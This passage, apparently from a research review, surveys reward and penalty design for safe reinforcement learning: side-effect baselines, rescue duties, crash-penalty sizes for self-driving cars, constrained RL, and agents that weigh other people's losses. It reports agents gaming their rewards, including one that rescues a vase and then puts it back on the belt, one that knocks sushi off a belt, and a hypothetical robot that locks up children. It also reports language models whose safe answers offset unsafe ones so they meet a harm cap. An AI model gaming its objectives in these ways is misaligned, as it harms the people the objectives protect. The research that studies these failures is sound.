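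| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its last action | Neither |

The choice of the measure d also matters. The simplest measure depends on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so the agent's penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all possible states, so it grows with the damage. They also tested attainable utility, a related measure of how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed.

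The test for interference used a small gridworld restaurant, where a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. On a scale from 0 for interfering to 1 for the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two finer measures, the score fell to 0. The starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent avoided a penalty by knocking the dish off the belt first. With the other two baselines, agents scored close to 1.

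In another test, the belt carried a vase that would break when it reached the end, and the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking it off. Under several penalties with the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline at every later step, and letting it break stopped the penalties. Versions that penalised only irreversible losses avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

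The stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from work by Alexander Turner and others, penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the action later. Some effects are delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on a moving belt. To catch these, the method compares forecasts of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, with and without its latest action. Agents with this baseline neither took the sushi nor put the vase back.

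The agent lifted the vase off the belt because it earned a reward of 50 for doing so. The stepwise baseline kept it from undoing the rescue but gave it no reason to attempt one, and the same would be true if the vase were a child. Of the three baselines, only the starting state would give an agent a reason to attempt a rescue without a reward, because a broken vase is a permanent departure from the start. But an eaten lunch is also a permanent departure, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. A robot with this baseline might well save the child at the pond, but it might also stop the child from going home.

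Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) made the conflict precise in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They start from a default policy, such as doing nothing, and set the task reward to zero. If another policy scores better than the default on the added signal, that signal gives the agent an incentive to interfere. By this definition the robot guarding the pond is interfering, because −1 is still better than −3 when it has no task.

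Their method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only those that would have remained achievable by default. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without this restriction and in none with it. In a version that used a neural network to estimate the reward, the rates were 0.64 and 0.05 per episode. They also proved that in deterministic environments no policy can earn more of this added reward than the default, so an agent trained on that reward alone, with inaction as its default, could never gain by rescuing anyone. This follows from their aim, since they do not count bad outcomes as side effects unless the agent caused them.

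The 2020 paper also identifies a flaw in the stepwise baseline. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, a robot that leaves a garden gate open on its way out would have no reason to go back and shut it before a child wanders through. The earlier paper describes a related gap. A driver on a winding road who does nothing will crash and spill any coffee in the car, so an agent at the wheel is never penalized for spilling it.

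Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent doesn't undo what it has saved. The designer would reward the agent at every step for which the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. In an episode of fixed length, this is equivalent to a penalty for every step at which the vase is broken. The resulting signal depends on the state of the vase, regardless of who or what caused it.

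### Babies, cats and people in the water

An early experiment on both restraint and rescue comes from Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted designers to be able to specify a task without listing every ethical rule, and proposed to take the rules from records of how people behave. Their method adds one of three numbers to the task reward:

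- −c₁ × D, if people rarely take the action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are;
- +c₂ × D, if people usually take the action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are;
- 0 in all other cases.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's probabilities for its actions differ from people's and falls to zero as the two become the same. The designer sets the weights c₁ and c₂ and decides what counts as "rarely" and "usually". Wu and Lin use the penalty for things an agent should not do, such as hurting people, and the bonus for things it should do, such as helping an injured person.

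In the first task, a robot crossed a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. It earned 20 points for reaching the milk and lost 1 for each step that didn't reach it. Sixteen babies were on the floor, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforted the baby if it was crying and hurt it otherwise. The task reward ignored the babies, and 48,620 routes tied for shortest. With the added signal, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly as before. It also comforted more babies than the people in the records, who did so only when they happened to be next to one. Reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps, so the robot could plan a route that comforted several.

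The other two tasks used a simulated road. In one, the car had to avoid injured cats as well as other cars. In the other, elderly people with dementia had wandered into traffic, and the car rescued them by driving through their position, which the simulation treated as picking them up. Wu and Lin note that rescue is harder to learn because a driver can avoid a cat in several ways but can reach a person in only one. The added signal greatly reduced the number of cats hit without significantly increasing collisions. It also greatly increased the number of people rescued, though it slightly worsened driving performance.

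Wu and Lin generated the "human" records synthetically, using random walks that followed the ethical rules (with probability 0.95 in the milk task). The experiments show that an agent can recover a rule from noisy examples of behavior that follows it, but not whether records of real people would contain the rule clearly enough.

The experiments also do not show that the bonus was necessary for rescue. If nearly everyone stops for a crying baby, walking past is rare and could incur the penalty. Wu and Lin did not run the rescue tasks without the bonus, so we cannot tell how much the penalty would have achieved alone.

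*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment, did separate the signals. Its gridworld was based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 per step. It could smash vats, some with a person trapped inside. One added signal was a side-effect penalty with a stepwise baseline. The other, an empathy term, estimated how much an action would improve or worsen the trapped person's position. The estimate drew on the agent's own experience, which included getting stuck in vats.

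| Signals used in training | Rescue rate in four layouts with a trapped person |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 98.7% in one layout, 0 to 3.5% in the others |
| Task reward and side-effect penalty | 0 to 0.3% |
| Task reward and empathy term | 99.8% to 100% |
| All three | 99.5% to 99.8% |

The 98.7% was an accident of the layout, because the vat stood in the agent's way and smashing it opened a shortcut. The side-effect penalty stopped even these accidental rescues. It was still useful where nobody was trapped. In the simplest layout of that kind, agents with only the task reward and the empathy term smashed almost every vat, while adding the penalty saved over 99% of them. The grids are tiny, but the comparison shows that a penalty for changing the world can prevent rescue.

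In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) trained restraint and rescue separately. Her simulated robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge, where it can knock people into the river and others can fall in by themselves. One neural network learns to make deliveries, a second estimates the risk of pushing someone in and blocks dangerous moves, and a third learns to rescue people. The robot also learns rules from a judge's corrections, which determine which duty applies and which takes priority.

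In one test, the quickest way to a drowning person led past someone standing on a bridge, and the robot had learned to put rescue first. Over 1,000 runs, it saved the drowning person 761 times and pushed the other person off the bridge 456 times. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning at each step from 0.1 to 0.3, the robot made only 413 rescues but pushed the other person off 450 times. Dargasz argues that the priority can be justified if the judge does not know these probabilities. Most people who knew them would probably want the robot to take them into account.

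The rescue skill was also narrow. In a different layout, the robot made 536 rescues in 1,000 runs and missed almost nobody. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, it made 99 rescues, because it kept heading for the old spot. After she trained a new rescue network, the robot made 417.

The rescue network learned from a positive reward. Dargasz was careful to give it only once, when nobody was left in the water, which also ended the training episode. A reward for each rescue would probably have taught the robot to push people in first. At the pond, if the robot gained 10 points and lost 1 for each rescue, pushing someone in and rescuing them would earn it 9, much as the bicycle in the earlier example gained by riding back and forth. An outcome penalty avoids this problem because pushing a child in and pulling them out again earns the robot at best zero, the same as if the child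 had stayed dry.

### When can a designer penalise a failure to act?

Li and Shi meant their rule against penalising omissions to prevent penalties for a lack of progress, which an agent may be unable to avoid even by trying harder. A duty to guard one pond is different because the robot has a clear task that it can perform. Whether a penalty for neglecting such a duty is safe depends on how the designer defines neglect.

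The duty to rescue needs a deadline. Dargasz imagines a person who cannot get out of the river but is in no danger of drowning. A robot that keeps putting off the rescue never definitely fails, because it might still help later, so it is never penalised. Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, whose violation always shows up within a finite time, and liveness properties, which require only that something good happens eventually. A constraint on behaviour can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. The designer can turn the duty into a safety property by requiring the rescue within a minute, or can penalise the robot for every second that the person spends in the water.

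The agent must also be able to fulfil the duty. Dargasz considers limits of zero on both people pushed and people drowned, and points out that in a dilemma this could forbid every action. One alternative is to keep the limit of zero for pushing but allow a small number of drownings, which treats harm the robot causes as worse than harm it fails to prevent.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests language models with a similar concern in mind. An AI assistant can use an override code that stops an emergency alert and so prevents a person's rescue. A second model reads the transcript and judges whether the assistant chose to let the person die. Under the second model's instructions, letting the person die counts as harmful only if the assistant could have saved them and chose not to for the sake of some other goal. The instructions exempt an assistant that was technically unable to help, was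 unsure and erred on the side of caution, or entered the code believing it would send help. These exemptions are fair, but they make the verdict depend on what the assistant understood, which is harder to check than whether it entered the code.

Checks on events are more reliable, provided that they match what people mean by the duty. A program can detect whether the robot reached the water within ten seconds, or whether a clinical chatbot's answer left out a required warning. In Dargasz's bridge example, the check didn't match the duty. Her judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge whenever someone was on it, but the penalty applied only if the robot pushed the person off. A robot could therefore violate the duty by crossing while someone was on the bridge, yet receive no penalty.

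Extending the pond example shows another reason why a general demand to prevent harm wherever possible fails. Suppose there are ten ponds with a child at each, and the robot can guard only one. To make the shed less attractive, we now lower the robot's score by 2 for locking up a child, twice as much as for guarding a pond.

| Robot's choice | Penalty covers one assigned child | Penalty covers all ten children |
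|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | −3 | −30 |
| Guards one pond | −1 | −28 |
| Guards one pond and locks up the other nine children | −19 | −19 |

If the robot is responsible for one child, it guards that child's pond and leaves the others alone. If it is responsible for all ten, guarding one pond barely reduces its expected loss, and its best policy is to lock up nine children. A higher penalty for using the shed would stop this only once it exceeded 3 per child, and the robot would then leave those nine at the water's edge unwatched.

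## How large must the penalty be?

A finite penalty determines how much task reward is enough to outweigh a harm. On the fifteen squares, the detour around the child becomes optimal once the penalty exceeds 1.54. If the designer raises the reward for reaching the shelf from 10 to 100, that threshold rises to 15.4, and a robot with a penalty of 2 drives through the child again. People have sometimes treated fines in a similar way, as the price of doing what the fine was meant to discourage. Whether the penalty deters the agent depends on how much reward the agent gains by causing the harm.

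### Indifference points for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to calculate this price from a reward function without training anything. They compare three outcomes for a self-driving car: it reaches its destination, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. If G is the return from each outcome, then at some probability of success p, driving and staying parked are worth the same:

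G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point:

p/(1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked)).

The numerator is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is what it gains by arriving instead of staying parked. In the paper's example, arriving returns 10, staying parked −5 and crashing −10. The ratio is 5/15, or one successful trip for every three crashes. If each trip is 1 km long, the car covers a third of a kilometre on successful trips for every crash, plus half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash, for a total of 0.83 km per crash. Any car that crashes less often than that scores better than one that stays parked.

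Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate whether a guaranteed crash halfway along a route scored higher than staying parked. It did under seven of the nine reward functions, although one of the seven was for a racing video game. In the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress added 1 point and total collision damage subtracted 0.00002. A car that crashed halfway along a 1 km route scored about 501, and a parked car scored zero.

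The most cautious of the nine reward functions was for a car driving through crowds. The penalty for a collision at the car's average speed was about 2,300 points. The car also lost a point for every second it waited, so a successful trip earned 89 points more than staying parked for the full two minutes. Driving therefore scored the same as staying parked if the car crashed once per 25 or so successful trips of 40 metres each, or once every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The penalty would have to exceed four million points for a car with those drivers' crash rate to score no better than a parked one.

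These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and trip lengths, though they expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. An indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. If careful driving takes no longer than careless driving, even a tiny penalty makes it optimal. The size of the penalty matters when driving carefully takes longer, as it does whenever a car has to wait for someone to cross.

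### Why designers choose small penalties

Designers had a practical reason for small penalties: if the penalty for crashing is too large, a car scores better by staying parked. If a successful trip earns 1 point, a crash loses P points and staying parked scores zero, a car that crashes on a share q of its trips does better by driving only if P is less than (1 − q)/q. The same rule applies to whether a language model should answer or abstain.

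| Share of trips that end in a crash | Penalty above which staying parked scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 |

A beginner that crashes on every second trip falls into the inaction trap if the penalty is above 1. But a penalty of 1 is far too low for a finished car, because it makes driving worthwhile for any car that completes more than half its trips. The right penalty for training therefore grows with the agent's skill. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues set their rewards by trial and error, adjusting them until the agent learned to drive acceptably. This method favours penalties that suit a learner rather than a finished car.

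Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at the level society would demand, but starting training with a much smaller one and raising it as the car improves. Alternatively, the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

Later reward designs were more detailed but generally did not fix the problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most designers still added up separate terms for safety, progress and comfort, often with weights tuned by hand. Many gave the same penalty for a scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only method the review found for checking a reward function was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

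Newer designs vary widely. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, so two crashes cancel out one successful trip if we ignore the rewards and penalties at each step. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a penalty of about −3,000, but how cautious that is depends on the reward the car gets for each step without a crash. Other designs, such as the one in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), add a graded penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles. This lets the car learn from near misses, but someone still has to decide how heavily to weigh a crash against a successful trip.

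### Calculating a penalty that is large enough

For some tasks, a designer can calculate a sufficient penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. They prove that the optimal policy minimises the chance of ending in an unsafe state if the penalty there is larger than

(R_max − R_min) × D / C.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. D is the longest time, on average, that the agent could take to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends safely. It is 1 in a fully predictable world and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. If rewards range from −1 to 10 and D is 20 steps, a penalty just above 220 is enough when C is 1, but it must exceed 2,200 when C is 0.1.

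The designer rarely knows D or C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns, using the best and worst returns it expects. In their gridworld with a lava pit, larger penalties made the policy safer but slowed learning. Under their definition of safety, avoiding harm always takes priority over completing the task, so a car that can end the task safely by staying parked should never drive if every trip carries some risk.

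### A sweep over penalty sizes

The calculations so far assume that the agent finds the best policy. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports the results of training agents under a range of penalties. The tests used SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die by fixed rules. The agent earned rewards for its task and lost points for disturbing patterns unrelated to the task, with the lost points multiplied by a weight λ.

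In the easiest task, the agent had to remove certain patterns. While λ was small, its value hardly affected the agent's success or the damage it did. Above about 0.35, success dropped quickly, and soon afterwards the damage fell to almost nothing because the agent had given up on the task. No value in between gave both high success and low damage.

In a harder task, the agent had to build new patterns among existing ones. A combined score added points for success and speed and subtracted points for damage. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, worse than the zero it would have got by doing nothing.

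In the third task, the agent had to reach an exit by passing through either a region of fragile patterns or a region of robust ones that soon recovered from any disturbance. The researchers varied λ and the discount factor γ. They had expected a higher γ to help the agent find distant exits, but it made little difference to the score. Larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, though it remained substantial, and no combination reliably taught the agent to take the robust route. The penalty could reduce an agent's reward when it did damage, but the agents had not learned to tell which patterns were fragile, just as a robot might be unable to distinguish a child from a cardboard box.

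### Setting a cap instead of a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the main alternative to a fixed penalty, the designer chooses how much harm is acceptable and lets the training process find the price. The agent has to

maximise R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the expected task reward under policy π, H(π) is the expected harm and d is the cap. The usual method turns this into a single score with an adjustable weight λ:

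R(π) − λ × (H(π) − d).

The agent changes its policy to raise this score. The training program then updates the weight,

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (H(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of each adjustment. The weight rises while harm is above the cap and falls while it is below. A fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, a slow route or no route. On the fast route, it earns 10 points and bumps into a pedestrian on 10% of trips. On the slow route, it earns 6 points and bumps into a pedestrian on 2% of trips. Each bump subtracts λ points.

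| Penalty weight λ | Best choice | Reward per trip | Trips with a bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Fast route | 10 | 10% |
| 50 to 300 | Slow route | 6 | 2% |
| Above 300 | Stay parked | 0 | 0% |

Now suppose the cap is 6%, λ starts at zero, η is 100, and the robot always takes the best route for the current λ. Each round on the fast route raises λ by 4. After thirteen rounds λ reaches 52 and the robot takes the slow route, which lowers λ to 48, so the robot returns to the fast route. It then alternates between the two, averaging 8 points a trip with bumps on exactly 6% of trips. No fixed weight would reliably produce this mixture, because the robot would always choose the same route unless the weight were 50, where the two routes tie.

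Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that in some problems no fixed weight gives the best solution within the cap. In their example, any weight below 1 has no effect, while any weight above 1 drives the capped quantity to zero and greatly worsens performance on the task. The SafeLife agents' sudden change near 0.35 looks similar, though nobody has shown it has the same cause.

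Ramirez and colleagues also compared how hard the two methods are to tune. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70%, and tried the same 20 numbers first as fixed weights and then as values of η. None of the fixed weights brought the average to within a percentage point of the target, though a finer search might have found one that did. Fifteen of the 20 numbers did so when used as values of η. The classifier trained with the adjustable weight was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the one trained with the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

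They also argue that a cap makes developers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated cap, and raising the cap visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes it, but can pass for routine tuning.

However, a cap also permits harm up to its limit. The delivery robot could keep bumps down to 2% of trips, but it lets them reach the full 6% because λ falls whenever the rate is below the cap. If the cap covers only harm that the robot causes, the robot has no more reason to rescue anyone than it had under an act penalty.

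### How well do caps work in practice?

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, compared caps and penalties in a driving simulator that replayed real traffic recorded in six American cities. Their basic reward gave 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, plus smaller amounts for speed and progress. A separate cost measured the risk to everyone on the road, calculated as the chance of a collision times its likely severity. They tested the trained cars on 75 new scenes:

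| Training method | Average risk to other road users |
|---|---|
| Basic reward only | 0.398 |
| Cost added as a fixed penalty | 0.158 |
| Cap, without a memory of earlier moments | 0.213 |
| Cap, without extra practice on rare dangerous moments | 0.165 |
| Cap, with both | 0.071 |

The full method did best, but the two simpler capped versions did no better than the fixed penalty, so the cap alone does not explain the result. The results also varied widely between scenes. Li and Okhrin found that the cost was close to zero at most moments, so the car had little to learn from without extra practice on the exceptions. When they trained the full method to limit only the car's own risk, the average risk to others was still only 0.099. Much of the protection therefore came from the car limiting its own risk.

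Adjusting the weight automatically can also go wrong. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the weight tends to overshoot and swing back, so agents break the cap during training. The delivery robot broke it for thirteen rounds before it first slowed down. If η were 10,000, the robot would alternate between the fast route and staying parked, averaging only 5 points a trip. Stooke and colleagues reduced the swings by also basing the weight on the current excess and how fast harm is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces them further with a controller that estimates and offsets disturbances, though so far only in simulation.

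Researchers have applied the same approach to language models, with one model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. Some have since stopped using the adjustable weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) attributes unstable training to it and returns to a fixed penalty, but applies it only to the amount by which an answer exceeds the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. A model that meets a cap in training may still exceed it in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the model under a deliberately strict cap and then runs a statistical safety test on the finished model.

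### When an average hides who gets hurt

A cap on expected harm limits only the average, so an agent can meet it and still cause severe harm in a few cases. With language models, safe answers can cancel out unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives a very safe answer to one prompt, with a harm score of −10, and an unsafe answer to another, with a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a cap of zero.

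Peng and colleagues started with a model that met such a cap even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average cap did not make it safer. They then replaced every negative score with zero, so that extra caution on one prompt could no longer offset harm on another. In the example, this change makes the average 2.5, and the model no longer meets the cap. Training with this change reduced the number of unsafe answers.

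Where harm scores are never negative, many harmless runs can still hide a few very harmful ones. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded safety costs during the training of a simulated car that had to reach a goal among hazards:

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1 run in 10 | Cost exceeded in 1 run in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Adjustable weight | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
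| Adjustable weight, smoothed as by Stooke and colleagues | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the average of the worst runs | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The smoothed method had a lower average cost than the ordinary adjustable weight but a higher cost in the worst runs. Sauté shows the agent how much of its allowance remains, so that the agent can become more careful as the allowance runs out. Sauté earned almost as much task reward as the other methods.

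Work on language models has moved in the same direction. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires that harm above any given level be no more likely than it is with a reference model. The resulting models were more robust to safety violations than models trained under a cap on average harm, and about as helpful. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set the penalty weight separately for each situation.

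These methods limit bad answers, bad runs and bad situations, but harm can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Suppose the only person the delivery robot bumps into on its fast route is a deaf man who crosses it every day. In 100 trips, half of them on the fast route, the robot hits him five times and one other person once. No single trip is unusually harmful, and the average harm is the same as if the robot had hit six different people once each.

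Li and Okhrin partly address this by adding two terms to their cost function, one that grows with the differences in risk between road users and one that grows with the worst harm anyone could suffer. Their estimate of severity also accounts for mass, so a cyclist counts as suffering more than the driver of the car that hits him. A designer can go further by giving each person or group a separate cap with its own weight. If the deaf man's cap is one bump in 100 trips, the robot can take the fast route on only one trip in ten, and its average reward falls from 8 points to 6.4.

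## Can the penalty be drawn from the other party's own losses?

Even with a separate cap for each person, someone has to decide what counts as harm. A program that counts only collisions will not penalize a robot for parking across a wheelchair ramp, and no designer can list every way of hurting people. Several research groups have tried to calculate the penalty from the other party's welfare, so that anything that makes that party worse off lowers the agent's score. The designer can supply the welfare values, or the agent can estimate them from its own experience or from the other party's behaviour.

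### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, imagine an agent that finishes its task and leaves, after which others use the same space. Take a robot that cooks in a shared student kitchen. Let V(s) be the return that the next cook can expect if the robot leaves the kitchen in state s. The robot gets its ordinary reward at every step, multiplied by a weight α₁. At its last step it also gets

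γ × α₂ × F(s),

where F combines the values of V for everyone who might come next. The designer supplies a list of possible value functions with a probability for each. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the robot ignores other people, and if α₁ is zero, it ignores its own task. They tried three versions of F:

- the average of V(s) over the list;
- the lowest V(s) on the list;
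- the average of min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the robot found the kitchen.

The version with s₀ is the closest to a pure penalty. The robot loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than before, but gains nothing by leaving anyone better off. It therefore has no reason to help a person who was already badly off when it arrived.

The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* tested the average in a simulated kitchen where a cook lost one point for every step, and the robot had no rules about fridges or ovens. When the robot had no concern for others, it left the fridge open, which spoiled the food and stopped the next cook from making anything. With both weights at 1, it spent one extra step closing the fridge. In another test, it turned on an oven it did not need, which saved the next cook two steps.

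The method can also make an agent protect one party from another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot, Alice and Bob, who each walk to an exit and lose 1 per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers. A robot that gives Alice no weight walks through the garden, and one that gives her a weight of 1 walks around it. At a weight of 10, the robot also builds a fence to keep Bob out. It loses 50 by building the fence, but sparing Alice a loss of 20 is now worth 200 to it, compared with 20 at a weight of 1. An act penalty would not have led the robot to build the fence, because Bob would have done the damage.

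When the weight α₂ was set high in a simulated workshop, the robot carried so much material for the next worker that the average reward of the two fell. If the next person's expected return is negative, the robot can also put off that penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if the robot is penalised for each step, there is no discounting and finishing is possible, because the step penalties for carrying on for ever would exceed any finite penalty.

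### Imagining a swap of places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, do without a list of other people's value functions and have the agent apply its own. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's running estimate of the return that follows action a in state s, which in deep Q-learning comes from a neural network. Bussmann and colleagues add a second network. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state s* in which the agent and the other party have swapped places, and trains the second network towards

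β × [r + γ max Q(s′, a)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s*, a).

The part multiplied by β represents the agent's own prospects, and the rest represents what its prospects would be in the other party's place. The agent uses the second network to choose its actions, and β sets how selfish the agent is.

Suppose a cat is in a robot's way. If the robot drives into the cat, its own prospects are worth 100, but in the cat's place it would be out of action and its prospects would be worth 0. If it goes around, its prospects are worth 95 in either place. Driving into the cat scores 100β and going around scores 95, so the robot goes around unless β is above 0.95.

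In the experiment, the robot earned a reward of 1 for each step it kept operating, and a collision harmed either the robot or the cat, depending on their positions. A harmed cat left the grid, which removed the only danger to the robot. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily. Less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it, although their reward had no term for the cat. In a second experiment, a robot and a person collected batteries, each worth less to its owner than the one before. They shared most equally when β was 0.5.

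The robot's imagining relied on hand-written code, which located the cat and constructed the swapped state even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view.

### Inferring losses from behaviour

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that the swap assumes the other party has the same goals as the agent. Their agent watches the other party and works out which rewards would explain its behaviour, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning. The agent then trains on

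β × R + (1 − β) × L × R̂,

where R is its own reward, R̂ is the reward it infers for the other party, and L rescales the inferred rewards to the same overall size as its own. The selfishness β changes with the situation:

β = logistic(c × ρ), with ρ = (other's prospects − own prospects) / largest gap.

The prospects are those that follow the agent's action, and the largest gap is the biggest that any available action would have produced. If an action leaves the other party much worse off than the agent, β falls and the other's reward counts for more. β rises if the action leaves the agent much worse off, which keeps a sympathetic agent from letting a predator eat it for the predator's benefit. The designer chooses c, which sets how sharply β reacts.

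Senadeera and colleagues tested the method in the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost chases the player. Pac-Man earned 100 for winning and lost 500 if the ghost caught him. After eating a power pellet, he could harm the ghost instead, which earned 50. With c at 1, β averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. Perfect predictions of the alternatives would have kept β below about 0.73, so the agent's predictions were presumably imperfect. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect he won more because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn.

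In another game, the agent could open a door between a second agent and its food, but doing so reduced the first agent's reward by 1. A selfish agent had no reason to open the door, but the sympathetic one usually opened it. It did so somewhat less often in a layout where the second agent benefited only later.

### Whose losses count most?

With several parties, how the designer combines their losses determines whether the weakest get any protection. Suppose a robot vacuums a flat shared by Anna, who works from home, and Ben, who has asthma. Anna loses points for noise, and Ben loses points for dust.

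| How often the robot vacuums | Anna | Ben | Sum | Worst-off person | Sum with Ben's losses doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0 | −18 | −18 | −18 | −36 |
| Daily | −5 | −14 | −19 | −14 | −33 |
| Hourly | −13 | −13 | −26 | −13 | −39 |

A robot that maximises the sum vacuums weekly and leaves Ben with all the losses. One that follows maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, vacuums hourly. Ben then loses 1 point less than he would with daily vacuuming and Anna loses 8 more, but under maximin her losses don't count as long as she is no worse off than Ben. A robot that counts Ben's losses double when it maximises the sum vacuums daily. In their 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues suggest a general form of this compromise, the generalised Gini rule, which gives more weight to whoever is worse off.

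Weights can backfire when a designer combines them with maximin. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* multiplies each party's expected return by its weight and then takes the lowest result. If returns are negative, as in the table, a larger weight makes a party more likely to be the lowest and so to get the agent's attention. If returns are positive, a larger weight makes a party less likely to be the lowest, so the agent may ignore the party that the designer meant to favour.

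Senadeera and colleagues' changing β also leans towards the worse-off party, but compares only two, the agent and one other.

Rewarding agents for the sum of everyone's outcomes can leave the worst-off with nothing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents in a game called Clean Up. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing. When each agent's reward also included the others' average outcome, the group harvested 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. In another group, agents estimated how well the others were doing and were penalized for differences in outcome. Each of them did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, though the group's total was about 12% lower.

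Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, turned maximin into a training signal. Their agents gather berries, which they can eat or throw to others. In one setting, only tall agents can see the berries in trees and only short agents can see those on the ground. An agent gains 0.4 when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. In groups trained this way, the worst-off member did better and total welfare was higher than in groups whose only incentive to cooperate came from the ordinary rewards.

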